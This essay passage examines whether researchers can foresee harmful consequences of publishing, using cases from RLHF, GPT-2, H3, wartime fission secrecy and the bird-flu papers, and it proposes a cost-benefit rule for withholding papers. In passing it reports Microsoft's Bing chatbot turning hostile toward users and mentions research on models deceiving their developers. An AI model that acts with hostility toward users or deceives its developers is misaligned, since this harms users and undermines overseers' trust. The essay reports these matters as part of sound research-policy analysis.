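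One critic replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to it. The critic thought ChatGPT had drawn roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic also doubted that others would soon have done the same, arguing that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab to have set up its own RLHF system, and that many of its staff had come from OpenAI. But DeepMind had also used RLHF in 2022, to train a chatbot called Sparrow.

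Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT was free, easy to use and designed for conversation. He thought a version trained only on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. People had underestimated language models, and the release of GPT-4 would probably have corrected that if ChatGPT had not.

Christiano and the critic disagreed less once they expressed the effect in time. The critic estimated total AI investment at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later, while the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. If RLHF accounts for half of that effect, the critic's figure for RLHF is four to eight weeks. That is roughly ten times the few days Christiano estimated, though his estimate covered only his own work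 and the critic's covered the whole technique.

Another critic argued that if somebody else would have invented RLHF anyway, Christiano's work could not have helped safety either. Christiano replied that doing something sooner still matters, so he accepted that the harm was real and that people have to weigh it against the benefit. His reply seems right to me, but it also weakens the defence that others would have done the work, because the capability gain came sooner too.

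Later evidence supports the critics on investment. Journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a history of OpenAI, reports that Google's leaders turned down an internal proposal to pool computing power for one giant model, and changed their minds only after ChatGPT came out. Chinese companies and investors also held back until then. But this evidence is about ChatGPT, and it is much less clear how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF.

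Microsoft's Bing chatbot provided a rough test in February 2023. It had apparently learned from example conversations without RLHF, and it became hostile to some users. The first critic took this as a sign that imitation alone could not produce a saleable product. Others blamed poor training data, since earlier models without RLHF had not shown some of the same faults. Nobody ran a proper test, which would have required releasing the same model with and without RLHF.

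RLHF later became a standard part of training chatbots, which fits Christiano's claim that others would have adopted it. But most developers adopted it after ChatGPT had shown that it worked, so their adoption is weak evidence of how long they would have taken on their own.

The first critic may have foreseen all this. The critic recalled arguing for two years before the debate that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models, and recalled that Christiano had doubted the effect would be so large. If this memory is accurate, someone could have made the right forecast from the technical details. But the critic was writing from memory, after ChatGPT's success, and admitted that the memory might be wrong.

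Christiano acknowledged that he had expected more advanced methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, to give interesting results with much smaller models. The methods turned out to need models about 100 times larger than he had expected. Small experiments caused similar errors about scale in research on training efficiency.

### GPT-2 and the lesson about scale

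OpenAI publicly predicted how people could misuse GPT-2 when it first released a version of the model in February 2019. It warned that people could use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and fake social media posts. The released version was about a twelfth the size of the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code.

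OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is weak evidence that misuse was rare, because machine-written text is hard to recognise. Still, GPT-2 does not seem to have done much harm. Its output was hard to control, and writing fake reviews by hand was already cheap.

The warning was probably wrong about GPT-2 itself, but it was a good forecast about that class of models, since people have used GPT-2's much stronger successors for every one of those purposes. A policy of withholding only dangerous models would have required OpenAI to know in advance which generation would be the first dangerous one.

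If the worry is capability gains, OpenAI was also careful about the wrong thing. It held back the model's weights, which are a data hazard in Bostrom's terms. But on the same day as its warning, it published a technical paper comparing four sizes of model and reporting that larger ones did steadily better across a range of tasks. That finding was an idea hazard. The weights lost their importance within a year or two, while the idea led to GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters.

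At least one person who was worried about the danger recognised the importance of scale early. Hao reports that Dario Amodei, who then led much of OpenAI's safety work and now runs Anthropic, saw in 2019 that scaling up language models might be the fastest path to human-level AI. He responded by arguing that OpenAI should scale them as fast as possible but not release the results immediately. Many colleagues doubted that the plan would work.

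### Scaling inside a safety team

Some of the researchers who scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 later founded Anthropic, and they have described the work as part of their safety research. In a conversation among co-founders that Anthropic published in late 2024, one calls RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because smaller models were not clever enough to learn from it. Another says the scaling work took place within the safety team, which thought forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously.

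These statements were made in hindsight by people whose company sells large language models, but some evidence from the time supports them. In 2019 Amodei told Hao that he wanted a language model "that humans can give feedback on and interact with", strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. So the safety motive was probably genuine, though it may not have been the only one.

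Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* describes how several of the company's future founders developed scaling laws in 2019, which showed that developers could improve AI predictably by making models larger and training them on more data. This was a very good forecast of which kind of work would drive capability gains, but it also showed other laboratories how to achieve them. A safety team that wants to warn people about such a trend has to publish evidence that it is real, and the same evidence gives investors a reason to pay for larger models.

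Critics say these researchers were in effect doing capabilities research, whatever they called it. Hao reports that because of GPT-3, DeepMind put more resources into language models and researchers at Google and Meta asked for the same, though most executives did not act until ChatGPT came out. One critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Hao's reporting counts against the usual defence that progress was inevitable, since hardly anyone else was willing to spend so much on an unproven idea. The estimate of a few years is still a guess, and it covers the effect of everyone at OpenAI, including people who had no safety motive.

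Christiano thinks the best argument against his old team concerns its part in training language models, and that RLHF is a side issue. But the two are hard to separate. If the team scaled up models in order to use RLHF on them, a complete 2017 forecast of RLHF's side effects would have had to include GPT-3. No checklist question about RLHF itself would have prompted researchers to predict that.

### Induction heads and H3

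In one case from interpretability research, the people who used a result were strangers to those who published it. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described induction heads, parts of a Transformer that continue a repeated pattern. If "Clarissa Dalloway" appears in a text and "Clarissa" appears again later, an induction head finds the earlier mention and makes the model more likely to predict "Dalloway" next. The researchers argued that induction heads might explain much of a model's ability to learn from the text it is given.

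In December 2022 a different group published H3, a design meant to replace most of the attention in a Transformer. Attention compares every word with every other, so the computation for a text of *n* words grows in proportion to *n*². H3 is a state space model, which instead carries forward a running summary of the text. Its computation grows with *n* log *n*. Ignoring constant factors, this reduces computation about 100-fold for 1,000 words and 6,000-fold for 100,000.

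Earlier state space models had been poor at language. The H3 group looked for the reason with small artificial tasks, including one that tested for the behaviour of induction heads. The older designs did badly at recalling an earlier word and comparing it with the current one, so the group built H3 to do both. In small models, H3 performed nearly as well as a Transformer.

Hobbhahn and Chan wrote about whether to publish interpretability work partly because of H3, so that part of the debate came after H3 was published. The induction-head researchers could have foreseen H3 only by guessing what people working on a rival to the Transformer were missing.

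Commentators disagreed about whether H3 mattered. Some saw it as the first real example of a previously theoretical danger. One sceptic replied that other authors had credited interpretability before, and that none of the resulting improvements had contributed to the best models. The sceptic argued that nearly all attempts to build extra structure into neural networks lose their value as models grow, and thought the case should hardly change anyone's mind either way.

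Others weighed the harms differently. One researcher thought interpretability was still far from dangerous and that barriers to publishing would harm a young field more than an occasional result like H3 would. Another was pessimistic because capabilities researchers seemed to be using interpretability more than alignment researchers were. This researcher recommended narrower projects, such as studying how models represent values, because anyone who used the results would probably use them for alignment.

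The strong form of the sceptical view has since become harder to defend. Mamba, a design from late 2023, borrows part of its structure from H3, and several companies have released large models that combine Mamba layers with attention. It is unclear how much research on induction heads contributed to this, because the H3 group also used an older memory test that did not come from interpretability and might have found the same weakness with that test alone.

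### Asking every author to predict

These cases are famous because of what happened later, so they cannot show how often researchers foresee consequences. Measuring that would require asking many researchers in advance, as NeurIPS did in 2020 when it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) sorts a sample of the statements by theme. The statements varied in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. The consequences they discussed included bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, which are mostly effects of using a finished system. A researcher could cover all of these well without considering whether the method would help others build more dangerous AI.

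*Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) also draws on papers from that conference. It accepts Collingridge's point about early prediction, but argues that authors could do better with help from other disciplines and with frameworks that prompt them to consider particular kinds of harm. This may well lead authors to think of more kinds of harm, but it would not necessarily help them judge which ones are likely, and a longer list usually means more false alarms.

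When nobody requires an impact statement, authors mostly write about benefits. *The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models* (2023) reviews papers on systems that produce speech and music, and finds that 65% mention a possible positive impact while fewer than 10% discuss any negative one. Harm was easy to foresee, because criminals had already used artificial voices for fraud. The few papers that did discuss harm raised that risk, along with deepfakes and copyright. The low rate of warnings is therefore better evidence of what authors think a paper is for than of what they can foresee.

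Twenty computer scientists interviewed for a study published in 2023 generally thought that anticipating the unintended consequences of their work was important, but they rarely did it. They had no established procedure for it, and academia rewarded them for publishing quickly.

Stanford University tries to change those incentives through its Ethics and Society Review. Researchers who apply to certain grant programmes, including one for AI, must describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from several disciplines then discusses the statement with them, and they receive no money until this review is complete. In a survey after the first year, more than half of the researchers felt that the review had influenced the design of their project. Dual use was among the issues the panel raised most often. The review is better timed than a statement in a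 finished paper, but it is subject to Collingridge's dilemma, like any early review.

Nobody appears to have checked either kind of statement against later events. Individual examples are encouraging. The GPT-3 paper, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2020, listed fraudulent academic essays among the likely misuses, and these became a problem for schools and universities after ChatGPT. But an example chosen because it came true doesn't show how many other predictions failed or how many harms went unmentioned. The 2020 statements are now six years old and many are still available, so a team could score them by asking independent judges which predicted harms occurred and which serious harms the statements left out. Until somebody does this, precision and recall will be available only for authors' predictions of success, not for their predictions of harm.

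## Whether physics, biology and weapons research recognised dangerous results in time

Physics, biology and weapons research offer older cases whose outcomes we know, while some of the harms that AI researchers worry about may still be years away. As with the famous AI cases, we can't use them to calculate a success rate for foresight, but historians can often tell who saw the danger, how early, on what grounds, and what they did about it.

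### Forty years of talk about atomic energy

Scientists discussed atomic weapons for decades before anyone knew how to make one. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a suitable detonator. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote that people would inevitably gain control of atomic energy, whether soon or in a century, and that scientists should consider themselves responsible for the consequences. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects these predictions and many others. A newspaper of the time proposed suppressing any research that might lead to the release of atomic energy.

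This was good foresight about a class of research, but it would have been hard to act on. Nobody knew which experiments would matter, so the newspaper's rule might have covered most of nuclear physics.

Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933. He had good reason. The year before, two physicists in his laboratory had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in 100 million caused a split. If each proton carried 1 million electronvolts, the experiment released roughly one six-millionth of the energy put into it.

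Rutherford was more careful than his dismissal of atomic energy as "moonshine" suggests, because he was speaking of the means and knowledge available in 1933. Around 1930 he had told a senior defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to Britain's defence, and in 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities. Einstein and Niels Bohr were also sceptical about atomic energy in the mid-1930s.

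According to Badash and colleagues, the optimists and the sceptics were all thinking about how to improve known processes. Nobody was prepared to believe that an atom could break into large pieces. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934, but thought it was making new, heavier elements. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the chemist Ida Noddack proposed the correct explanation that same year. She offered no proof, and her paper had little influence.

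### Szilard's early worry

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a way round Rutherford's problem. If a neutron could make an atom release two more neutrons, those could set off two more atoms, and so on. When each reaction causes *k* others on average, the number of reactions at step *n* is

$$N = k^n$$

With *k* = 2, *N* passes $10^{20}$ after 67 steps. With *k* below 1, the reaction dies out.

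Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He expected most people to think this premature "until it will be too late to take any action". Weart's 1976 history, *Scientists with a secret*, describes a cool response from Britain's leading physicists. They thought the chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions Szilard was then considering.

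The historian Alex Wellerstein defends those physicists and thinks people in 1934 may have been right to see Szilard as a crank. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, he points out that Szilard's patent assumed a reaction nobody had ever observed. Szilard also had the wrong mechanism in mind and planned to begin his search with iridium, which is far from uranium in the periodic table.

Katja Grace also wrote a 72-page case study of Szilard, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives its conclusions. She credits him with several important predictions, including that a chain reaction was possible and that the resulting bombs could matter in the conflict with Germany. She is less impressed by his patent, which neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. It is unclear which of the two he wanted it to do.

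Szilard's forecast was right, and we remember him because other scientists later discovered the reaction he needed. But in 1934 an official would have had trouble telling him apart from other inventors who had alarming ideas and no evidence.

### The attempt to stop publication in 1939

In December 1938, the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that neutrons could split uranium. The news became public in January. By Ord's account, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California each independently thought of a chain reaction within about a week.

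Fermi and Szilard still disagreed about what to do. Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play the possibility down. When Szilard first suggested secrecy, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard thought the cautious course was to assume that a chain reaction would happen and take precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot. As he recalls in *The Intellectual Migration*, he proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately, and publish nothing if splitting uranium turned out to release neutrons. He also said a telegram might follow. Weeks passed without one, so Joliot's team assumed the Americans had dropped the idea. In March it published the finding that neutrons were released.

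Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues had found the same thing, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay their papers. On 31 March Szilard's group telegraphed a full plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them and cooperating laboratories would exchange copies privately. Leading British physicists promised support. Bohr agreed to try, though he doubted that anyone could build a bomb this way. The group also recruited the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important physics paper in the United States.

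Joliot refused, and Weart reconstructs his team's reasons. They believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact. They wanted credit for their discoveries because they needed money to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They expected private copies to reach Germany anyway. They had also learned of an American press release that wrongly credited a group in Washington with already finding the crucial neutrons.

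On 22 April Joliot's team reported that each split released between three and four neutrons. The true number is about 2.5, but either figure made a chain reaction look possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

Joliot and Fermi both believed that laboratories everywhere were racing to detect the neutrons released by uranium fission. According to Weart, only their own two groups were doing such experiments. They had badly underestimated how much later the result would have come without them. AI researchers who say that somebody else would soon have published the same thing could be making the same mistake. This is only one case, though, and several people had thought of a chain reaction at almost the same time, but few laboratories had the equipment and the interest to test the idea.

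### What the secrecy achieved

Szilard kept trying to hold back publications after the war began. In February 1940 he withheld his own paper on how to design a nuclear reactor. In May he persuaded Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, to delay a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new element, later named plutonium, that would be suitable for a bomb.

Then, in June, the *Physical Review* published a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had made neptunium, which decays into plutonium. They had not seen the connection with bombs, but other physicists, some as far away as Britain, saw it and protested.

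Their protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a review system. He asked journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before publication. The committee circulated the papers by post, released the harmless ones and withheld the rest. Authors could expect their withheld papers to be published eventually with the original date. Within a few weeks the system covered all American research on fission, and physicists ran it without government help.

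This is the best example of scientists reviewing a whole field's papers before publication, but the conditions were unusual. Germany was defeating France when Breit wrote his letters, and the physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

Judging by Ord's dates, withholding Turner's paper on plutonium delayed the Germans, whom Szilard feared, by two months at most. In July 1940, about two months after Turner, German physicists worked out that plutonium could be used to make a bomb. British physicists did so in early 1941. The Soviet programme learned of it only in 1943, from spies. Withholding the paper may have delayed the Soviet Union by much more, but Soviet scientists overlooked the published neptunium paper for three years and might have missed Turner's too.

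Secrecy also revealed information, as Bostrom warns it can. In 1940 Soviet physicists noticed that well-known American physicists had stopped publishing in the journals, and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb.

### The graphite measurements

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In April 1940 Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbed very few, which made graphite a promising moderator. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper but gave way when George Pegram, a senior colleague, made the same request.

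In January 1941 Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, measured a much higher value than Fermi had for neutron absorption in graphite, and concluded that graphite would not work. The German programme turned to heavy water, which was extremely scarce. The historian Spencer Weart thought that publishing Fermi's number might have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give a different explanation. The German and American teams both relied on the same inaccurate figure for how carbon scatters neutrons, which distorted their results. After correcting for this, Park and colleagues find that Bothe's graphite did absorb neutrons more readily than any graphite Fermi's group tested in 1942.

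| Graphite | Absorption as reported | Corrected absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens, tested by Bothe in 1941 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| AGX, an early American grade | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Speer, from purer Pennsylvania coke | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| AGOT, the purified grade made for the first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 |

Pure carbon has a neutron absorption cross-section of about 3.2 millibarns. Fermi's 1940 estimate was 3.0, which Park and colleagues think he reached through errors that cancelled out. A repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. Bothe's estimate was 7.5, mainly because he did not know how much boron, a strong absorber of neutrons, his graphite contained.

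Another German physicist found the boron a few months later. The German army knew about the boron when it reviewed the programme in February 1942, but considered purer graphite practically impossible to make. American manufacturers had made theirs from an unusually clean petroleum coke they had found. Germany had received no American petroleum coke since January 1940 and was short of every kind of coke for its steelworks.

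If this account is right, German physicists would have learned from Fermi's number that pure carbon worked, but they still wouldn't have had any. Ord adds that Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and apparently nobody in Germany noticed. So the best-known success of wartime scientific secrecy probably made little difference. Withholding the number was still reasonable, since nobody at Columbia could have known how bad German coke was. Grace similarly thinks that Szilard's efforts as a whole probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

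### How much the theory helped

Once fission had been discovered, physical theory made its danger unusually easy to judge. Physicists already knew roughly how much energy an atom held, and they could see that a growing chain reaction depended on whether *k*, the average number of new fissions caused by each fission, could exceed 1. They could also measure how close they were. In May 1942 a test pile of uranium and graphite reached 0.995, so Fermi's group knew that a larger pile with slightly purer graphite would probably sustain a chain reaction.

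The theory was much less help in predicting whether and when anyone would build a bomb. In 1939 Bohr, Fermi and Joliot all doubted that it would happen soon, if at all. They were picturing tons of natural uranium, and were right that this would not explode. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, calculated that a small amount of one rare form of uranium would be enough. American officials still thought a bomb too difficult until a British visitor persuaded them otherwise in 1941. Badash and colleagues report that many physicists in 1939 thought any bomb would be built by the next generation, but the United States had a bomb six and a half years after fission was discovered.

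### Mousepox

Biologists have no equivalent of *k*, and their best-known dangerous result surprised the researchers who produced it. A team in Australia was trying to control wild mice by making them infertile. In 2001 it reported that its modified mousepox virus had instead killed mice from a naturally resistant strain, as well as many vaccinated ones. Mousepox does not make people ill, but it is related to smallpox, so the result raised the fear that somebody could make smallpox resistant to vaccines.

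The team recognised the danger only after the mice died. It published the result anyway, partly to warn people that this was possible. Later that year, two other virologists argued in the same journal that the result had been predictable from earlier research. They may have been right, but they said so afterwards, and the experts who did the experiment had not expected it.

In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they were carried out or published. They included those that would make a vaccine ineffective and those that would help a disease spread.

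### The bird flu papers

Biologists already had a name for the hazard by 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced strains of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between ferrets through the air. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it very rarely spread from person to person.

The risk was easy to foresee, because the two teams had set out to learn whether bird flu could spread through the air between mammals. Even so, the US government funded both projects, and its biosecurity advisers examined the results only when the papers were awaiting publication. In December 2011 the advisers recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Flu researchers then paused such experiments for about a year.

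In March 2012 the advisers considered revised versions and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, but by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions had clarified the findings, and supporters of publication argued that the details would help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Officials had also failed to find a practical way to give the details only to people who needed them. Both papers appeared within three months.

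Although the advisers recognised the dangerous papers in advance, they disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the risk, and most of them changed their recommendation in just over three months. They did not dispute which papers to worry about, whereas the NeurIPS reviewers mostly flagged different papers from one another for ethics review.

### Screening for dual-use research

Biology journals that screen for danger have found very little. In 2002 the journals of the American Society for Microbiology received about 14,000 manuscripts. About 300 concerned especially dangerous microbes or toxins and received extra screening, and two of those went on to the society's publications board. The low number could mean that dangerous papers are rare, that authors don't submit them, or that reviewers miss them.

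In 2012 the US government adopted a policy on "dual-use research of concern", meaning life sciences research that people could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Researchers had to check whether a project involved one of 15 listed microbes and toxins, and whether it could produce one of seven listed effects. A list like this is easy to apply, but the mousepox experiment that did so much to start the debate would have passed without review, because mousepox was not among the 15.

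More than twenty years after the mousepox paper, the US government was still changing its definition of dangerous research. In 2024 it announced a broader policy, to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, the president signed an executive order requiring officials to revise or replace that policy within 120 days, and to pause funding for the most dangerous work in the meantime.

Some screening takes place outside government. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, note that bioRxiv and medRxiv, where biologists and medical researchers post papers before peer review, screen submissions for threats to biosecurity or health. arXiv, the equivalent site for robotics and most AI research, has no such screening.

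### Tracing weapons back to research

Military planners usually know which projects are meant to produce weapons, but they find it harder to tell which earlier research will matter. In the 1960s the US Department of Defense studied this in Project Hindsight, tracing 20 weapon systems back to about 700 advances that had made them possible. About 91% were advances in technology and 9% in science. Only 0.3%, or about two of the 700, came from undirected science, meaning research with no practical purpose.

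The National Science Foundation, which funds a lot of undirected science, sponsored a study called TRACES. It examined civilian innovations such as the contraceptive pill, the videotape recorder and the electron microscope. About 70% of the important events in their history came from research without a practical mission.

The results differed partly because Hindsight's limit of about 20 years would have excluded much of the undirected research that TRACES found. A study of the atomic bomb that went back 20 years from 1945 would likewise include the discoveries of the neutron and fission but leave out the discovery of radioactivity in 1896. The two projects also examined different kinds of product, and each sponsor got an answer that suited it.

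For somebody trying to recognise dangerous research, the results of Hindsight and TRACES are fairly consistent. An official who watched only directed research would have seen nearly everything that Hindsight counted. The undirected research in TRACES would have been much harder to judge, but society usually had decades to respond to it. Fission was an exception, because Hahn and Strassmann discovered it while doing basic chemistry less than seven years before the bombing of Hiroshima.

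Both projects began with successful products and worked backwards, so neither counted the research that led nowhere. Their findings can suggest how much someone monitoring the research would have missed, but not how many false alarms that person would have raised.

Governments have sometimes acted early when a weapon's purpose made the harm obvious. Sandberg gives the example of lasers designed to blind people, which a United Nations protocol banned in 1995. According to the Red Cross, this was the first time since 1868 that states had banned a weapon of military interest before anyone used it in battle. Interest in such lasers appears to have been low, which probably made agreement easier.

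### How far AI research shares these features

A theory helped physicists recognise the danger of fission, but AI researchers have nothing as precise. They can predict fairly well how a language model's loss will fall as they use more computation, but they cannot predict from the loss when a model will be able to carry out a serious cyberattack. The nearest thing to *k* may be the effect of AI on AI research. If each improvement makes possible more than one further improvement of the same size, progress could accelerate without much human help. Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether this condition is met, and a single paper is unlikely to settle the question the way the neutron count did for fission in 1939.

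AI research resembles atomic physics before 1938 in that many experts expect very powerful technology but disagree about when it will arrive and which discovery will produce it. The comparison is limited because AI systems already exist and people can watch them improve.

Named hazards are more useful because reviewers can list cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and automated AI research, then look for papers on those subjects. This should work for a hacking tool, much as it worked for the bird flu papers, but it will often fail for a general training method. Righetti and Boulanin similarly argue that in robotics, misuse is easy to foresee for navigation software but harder for fundamental research whose applications are not yet clear.

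Danger is also easier to recognise when the path from the result to the harm is short. The path from fission to the bomb was long and expensive. By Ord's figures, the American programme cost $1.83 billion and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. An effort that large gave governments something to control. Sandberg notes that they could restrict materials and key components, although they failed to keep the general principles of nuclear weapons secret. In AI, governments may similarly be able to restrict access to large amounts of computing power.

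A general training method is also many steps from any particular harm, but it is much easier to copy than a bomb. No single editor handles most of the important AI papers.

McMillan and Abelson missed the importance of their neptunium paper, while physicists who knew about the secret reactor work saw it immediately. An AI researcher could similarly publish the missing piece of another company's secret project. A reviewer who knew several companies' unpublished results might notice, but rival companies would be very reluctant to share them.

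## When an imperfect forecast is worth acting on

Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers, 10 of which will contribute to a dangerous capability. A screen catches 8 of those 10 but also flags 5% of the harmless papers, which is about 500. Only about 1.6% of the roughly 508 flagged papers will contribute to a dangerous capability.

These numbers are invented, and they overstate how well the screen would work. At the same rate of false alarms, a model as accurate as the one Tong and colleagues trained to predict citations would catch only about 4 of the 10. Human reviewers would probably catch fewer.

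The screen is still informative. A flagged paper is 16 times as likely to matter as one picked at random, while an unflagged paper has only a 0.02% chance of mattering. Whether to act on a flag depends on the benefits and drawbacks of withholding the paper.

### A rule for withholding

A simple rule is to withhold a paper when

*p* × *D* × *V* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the paper's method works elsewhere, people build on it and the outcome is dangerous. *D* is the number of months by which withholding the paper would delay that outcome, *V* is the value of each month of delay, and *C* is the loss from withholding it.

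Suppose that withholding a paper costs $500,000 and delays its result by six months, and that each month of delay is worth $10 million if the result is dangerous. If a flagged paper's result has a 0.016 probability of being dangerous, the expected benefit of withholding it is 0.016 × 6 × $10 million, or $960,000. This exceeds the cost, so the authors should withhold the paper. Changing one or two of these numbers can reverse the answer.

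| Case | Expected benefit | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged paper, as above | $960,000 | $500,000 | Withhold |
| Others would find the result within a month | $160,000 | $500,000 | Publish |
| A month's delay is worth only $2 million | $190,000 | $500,000 | Publish |
| Defenders need the paper, so withholding costs more | $960,000 | $2 million | Publish |
| The screen did not flag the paper | $13,000 | $500,000 | Publish |
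| Unflagged, but a month's delay is worth $1 billion | $1.3 million | $500,000 | Withhold |

The last row shows how someone can have little faith in screening and still want to restrict nearly everything. If delay is valuable enough, even a 0.02% chance justifies withholding a paper.

The rule also sets a minimum accuracy for forecasts. Authors should withhold when *p* is greater than *C*/(*DV*), which in the first case is 0.83%, or about one flagged paper in 120. The invented screen meets this threshold. The citation model would narrowly miss it, since only about 0.75% of the papers it flagged would matter. A forecast can be wrong about 99% of the papers it flags and still be worth acting on, but only if delay is very valuable and withholding does little harm. People probably disagree much more about the value of delay than about the accuracy of forecasts.

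One weakness of the rule is that it treats every month of delay as equally valuable. If software companies need six months to fix a set of flaws, a four-month delay achieves much less than two thirds of what a six-month delay would.

### Restricting a whole class

Now suppose the conference withholds every paper on training methods and model design, without judging them individually. Say this category has 3,000 papers, including 9 of the 10 that matter. Recall rises from 80% to 90%, but precision falls from 1.6% to 0.3%, because the category contains thousands of papers that the screen would have let through.

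The expected benefit per paper falls to $180,000, which is less than the cost. The class-wide rule catches one more important paper than the screen does, a benefit of $60 million, but it withholds about 2,490 more papers. The extra withholding is worthwhile only if it costs less than about $24,000 a paper, or if a month's delay is worth about $210 million instead of $10 million.

A class-wide rule does have some advantages. Authors cannot escape it by making an important method sound dull, and nobody can identify the important papers by noticing which ones are missing. It is also the better choice if screening is almost useless.

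### Why delay differs from permanent secrecy

Authors can publish a withheld paper later, but they cannot take back a published one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly argues in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that once developers release an open model, whose weights anyone can download, they can no longer revoke access or update the safeguards. Supporters of open models see this as an advantage, because no single company controls who may use them.

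This asymmetry can justify a delay even when the rule doesn't justify withholding a paper permanently. Take the flagged paper that would cost $2 million to withhold permanently. Publishing it has an expected harm of $960,000, so publishing is better. But suppose a three-month delay would cost $300,000 and give a laboratory time to test the method in a larger model. If the test always shows whether the method is dangerous, the authors can publish if it is harmless and withhold it if not. The expected cost is then $300,000 + 0.016 × $2 million, or about $330,000. If the test catches only half of the dangerous methods, the expected cost is about $800,000, still less than that of publishing immediately.

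If nobody tests the method during the three-month embargo, the authors learn nothing and have paid $300,000 for the delay alone. An embargo therefore needs somebody with the computing power and the motive to test the method in that time.

The best length for an embargo depends on how soon others would find the result. If they would find it at a constant rate after an average of *m* months, an embargo of *T* months produces an average delay of

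$$D = m\left(1-e^{-T/m}\right)$$

When *m* is 3, a six-month embargo delays the result by an average of 2.6 months, and permanent secrecy delays it by an average of 3. When *m* is 24, the average delays are 5.3 and 24 months. Permanent secrecy therefore adds little delay beyond the embargo unless others would take a long time to find the result.

Researchers can also publish only part of a result. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest preparing and releasing defensive tools first, or sharing some material only with other scientists. They warn that publishing a paper without its code often leads other people to write the code.

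One researcher who studied how other groups copied GPT-3 estimated that access to OpenAI's training code would have saved EleutherAI, a loose group of volunteers, about two months, but Meta only about two weeks. These are guesses with wide ranges, but it makes sense that leaving out code delays small groups more than large companies.

Under a 2024 proposal, the US government would appoint a coordinator to receive reports of dual-use capabilities and pass them to agencies and companies that could prepare defences before the public knew. This might work well for a model that can break into hospital computers, because the hospitals would know what to fix. It is less promising for a general training method, because nobody would know which defences to prepare.

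### What secrecy costs

Withholding a paper prevents outsiders from checking it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the method behind its R1 model and later put the paper through peer review at the journal *Nature*. DeepSeek had denied critics' allegations that R1 learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the *Nature* paper acknowledges that the training data could have unintentionally included such outputs. One expert told Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggest the method works without OpenAI's outputs. Those laboratories could not have tested the method if DeepSeek had kept it secret.

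Secrecy also slows safety research. In *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck argues that the most important knowledge outside researchers lack is how companies train models to behave well and what goes wrong when they do. For example, very little is public about how the leading companies shape a model's character or how they combine safety training with training for ability. Outsiders who study how a model might deceive its developers have to guess at both.

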